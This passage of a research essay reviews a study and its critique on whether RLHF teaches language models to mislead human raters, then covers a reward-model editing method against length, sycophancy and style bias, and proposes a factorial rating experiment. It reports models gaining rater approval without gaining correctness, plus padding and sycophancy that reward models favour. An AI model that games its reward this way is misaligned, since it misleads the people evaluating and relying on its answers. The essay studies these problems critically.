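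The training also had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of examples. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

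Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both programs the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, the model learned very little, which suggests the missing text was a large part of the problem.

A LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters often don't have time to check a long source.

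This is a reasonable defense of studying weak supervision, but a reward model that isn't given the story has much less information than a hurried rater. The original experiment shows that training can raise approval without raising correctness when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show how often ordinary preference training does this. The new experiment doesn't either, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found in the programming task, where the code also cut off some of the problems, explained most of the effect there.

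A new study could use the same three measures with a current model and sound training, and add the neutral rewrites that Wen and colleagues didn't have. It would need many questions, because in their sample of 250, a one-percentage-point change in correctness is only two or three answers.

### Which style features should a reward model ignore?

The developer of a reward model has to decide which stylistic habits to reward. For each feature, such as length or bold text, she needs to know how much it raises the reward and how much it helps readers when the content is the same. If a feature raises the reward without helping readers or giving them something they want, the reward should not depend on it.

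Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, show how to make a finished reward model less sensitive to chosen features. They selected seven in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The reward models they used represent an answer as a list of numbers, h, and calculate its score by giving each number a weight:

score = w · h + constant.

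For each feature, Liu and colleagues find the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. They then reduce the weights along that direction:

new w = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C.

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score, and with λ = 0.5 it changes the score half as much as before. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on a separate set of ordinary preferences by more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, it picks the features that seem to influence the scores most, without using data on which answers people preferred.

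Across five reward models, combining several of these edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style. On two other tests, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8% and from 67.0% to 73.9%.

The largest of these gains comes from a test that almost guarantees some improvement. Liu and colleagues built it from 1,000 Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer to one at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. Any edit that reduces how much a reward model's scores favor length will tend to improve its results on such pairs. The gain shows that the edits work as intended, but not that the reward model should ignore length, because the test leaves out every case where people preferred the longer answer.

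Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two small language models with one of the reward models before and after editing it, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the results:

| Language model | Training | Quality (1–10) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward model | 4.29 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 301 |
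| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward model | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 291 |

With the edited reward model, the answers were shorter and at least about as good, and Claude also rated them less sycophantic. So at least some of the length the original reward model encouraged was probably padding. But people might judge the answers differently.

Researchers using this method still have to decide which features belong on the list. The list includes hedging, although removing a hedge can change an answer's meaning. Liu and colleagues also estimate C from natural answers. Longer natural answers are often more complete, so an edit against length may also lower the reward for completeness. They choose edits for a whole dataset, even though the appropriate style depends on the task. Numbered steps, for example, help in a recipe but would be strange in a letter of condolence.

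A developer could choose which style features to remove by changing one at a time and testing readers' comprehension or success at a task. Removing the whole style at once might train the reward model to ignore numbered steps as well as emojis.

### One experiment for several questions

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and tests every combination. Here a researcher could vary the content, the style and what raters believe about the source:

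1. She collects both models' answers to each prompt.
2. An editor writes each answer's content in both the starting style and the trained style, which gives four texts per prompt.
3. Specialists check that the rewriting kept the content and record which texts are correct.
4. Each text appears with the label "older model" for some raters and "newer model" for others, chosen at random.
5. Raters see one version of an answer, score it from 0 to 100, and say whether they think it is correct.
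6. Other raters do the same for the two original answers, without labels.

These invented average scores extend the earlier example, in which the original answers scored 50 and 70:

| Content and label | Starting style | Trained style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting content, "older model" | 49 | 56 |
| Starting content, "newer model" | 54 | 61 |
| Trained content, "older model" | 55 | 66 |
| Trained content, "newer model" | 60 | 71 |

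Comparing the original answers gives a total effect of 20 points, which is the best guide to what users will prefer. With the label "older model", the trained content adds 6 points in the starting style and 10 in the trained style, as before. The trained style adds 7 points to the starting content and 11 to the trained content. The label "newer model" adds 5 points to every version.

The researcher can also estimate how much recognition contributed when there were no labels. The starting model's original answers scored 50, one fifth of the way from 49 to 54, and the trained model's scored 70, four fifths of the way from 66 to 71. If raters believed the labels and the rewriting did no damage, about 20% of them took the starting answers for the newer model's and about 80% took the trained answers for it. Recognition therefore added (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3 points, and the total effect divides into

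20 = 6 + 7 + 4 + 3.

The 6 points come from content alone, the 7 from style alone, the 4 from combining the two, and the 3 from recognition.

She should report all eight averages with their margins of error, because a single "style-adjusted" effect would hide the difference between 6 and 10. She should also report how often raters accepted correct and wrong texts in each style, how often the editor changed the content, and whether raters believed the labels. The results can't show which feature of the trained style matters, because the whole style changes at once. Testing every combination of the seven features in *BiasReducer* would take 128 (2⁷) styles.

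Collecting the ratings takes the most work. With 200 prompts and three raters for each version, the eight versions need 4,800 ratings and the unlabeled originals need another 1,200. An ordinary paired comparison with three raters per prompt needs 600 votes. The editor also has to produce up to 800 texts, and someone has to check them all.

Differences such as that between 6 and 10 are especially hard to measure. Muthumaraswamy and colleagues calculate that a trial comparing two groups needs 465 patients to detect a small effect, but a trial crossing drug with therapy needs 922 to detect an equally small interaction between them. They consider a trial of that size unrealistic for psychedelic therapy, where trials rarely have more than 100 patients. Collecting enough data is more realistic for language models, because one person can rate dozens of answers in an afternoon. However, ratings from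 the same person are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of ratings from different people.

Few researchers need the whole experiment. Someone interested only in recognition can label the original answers and doesn't need the editor. The 600 votes are enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model.
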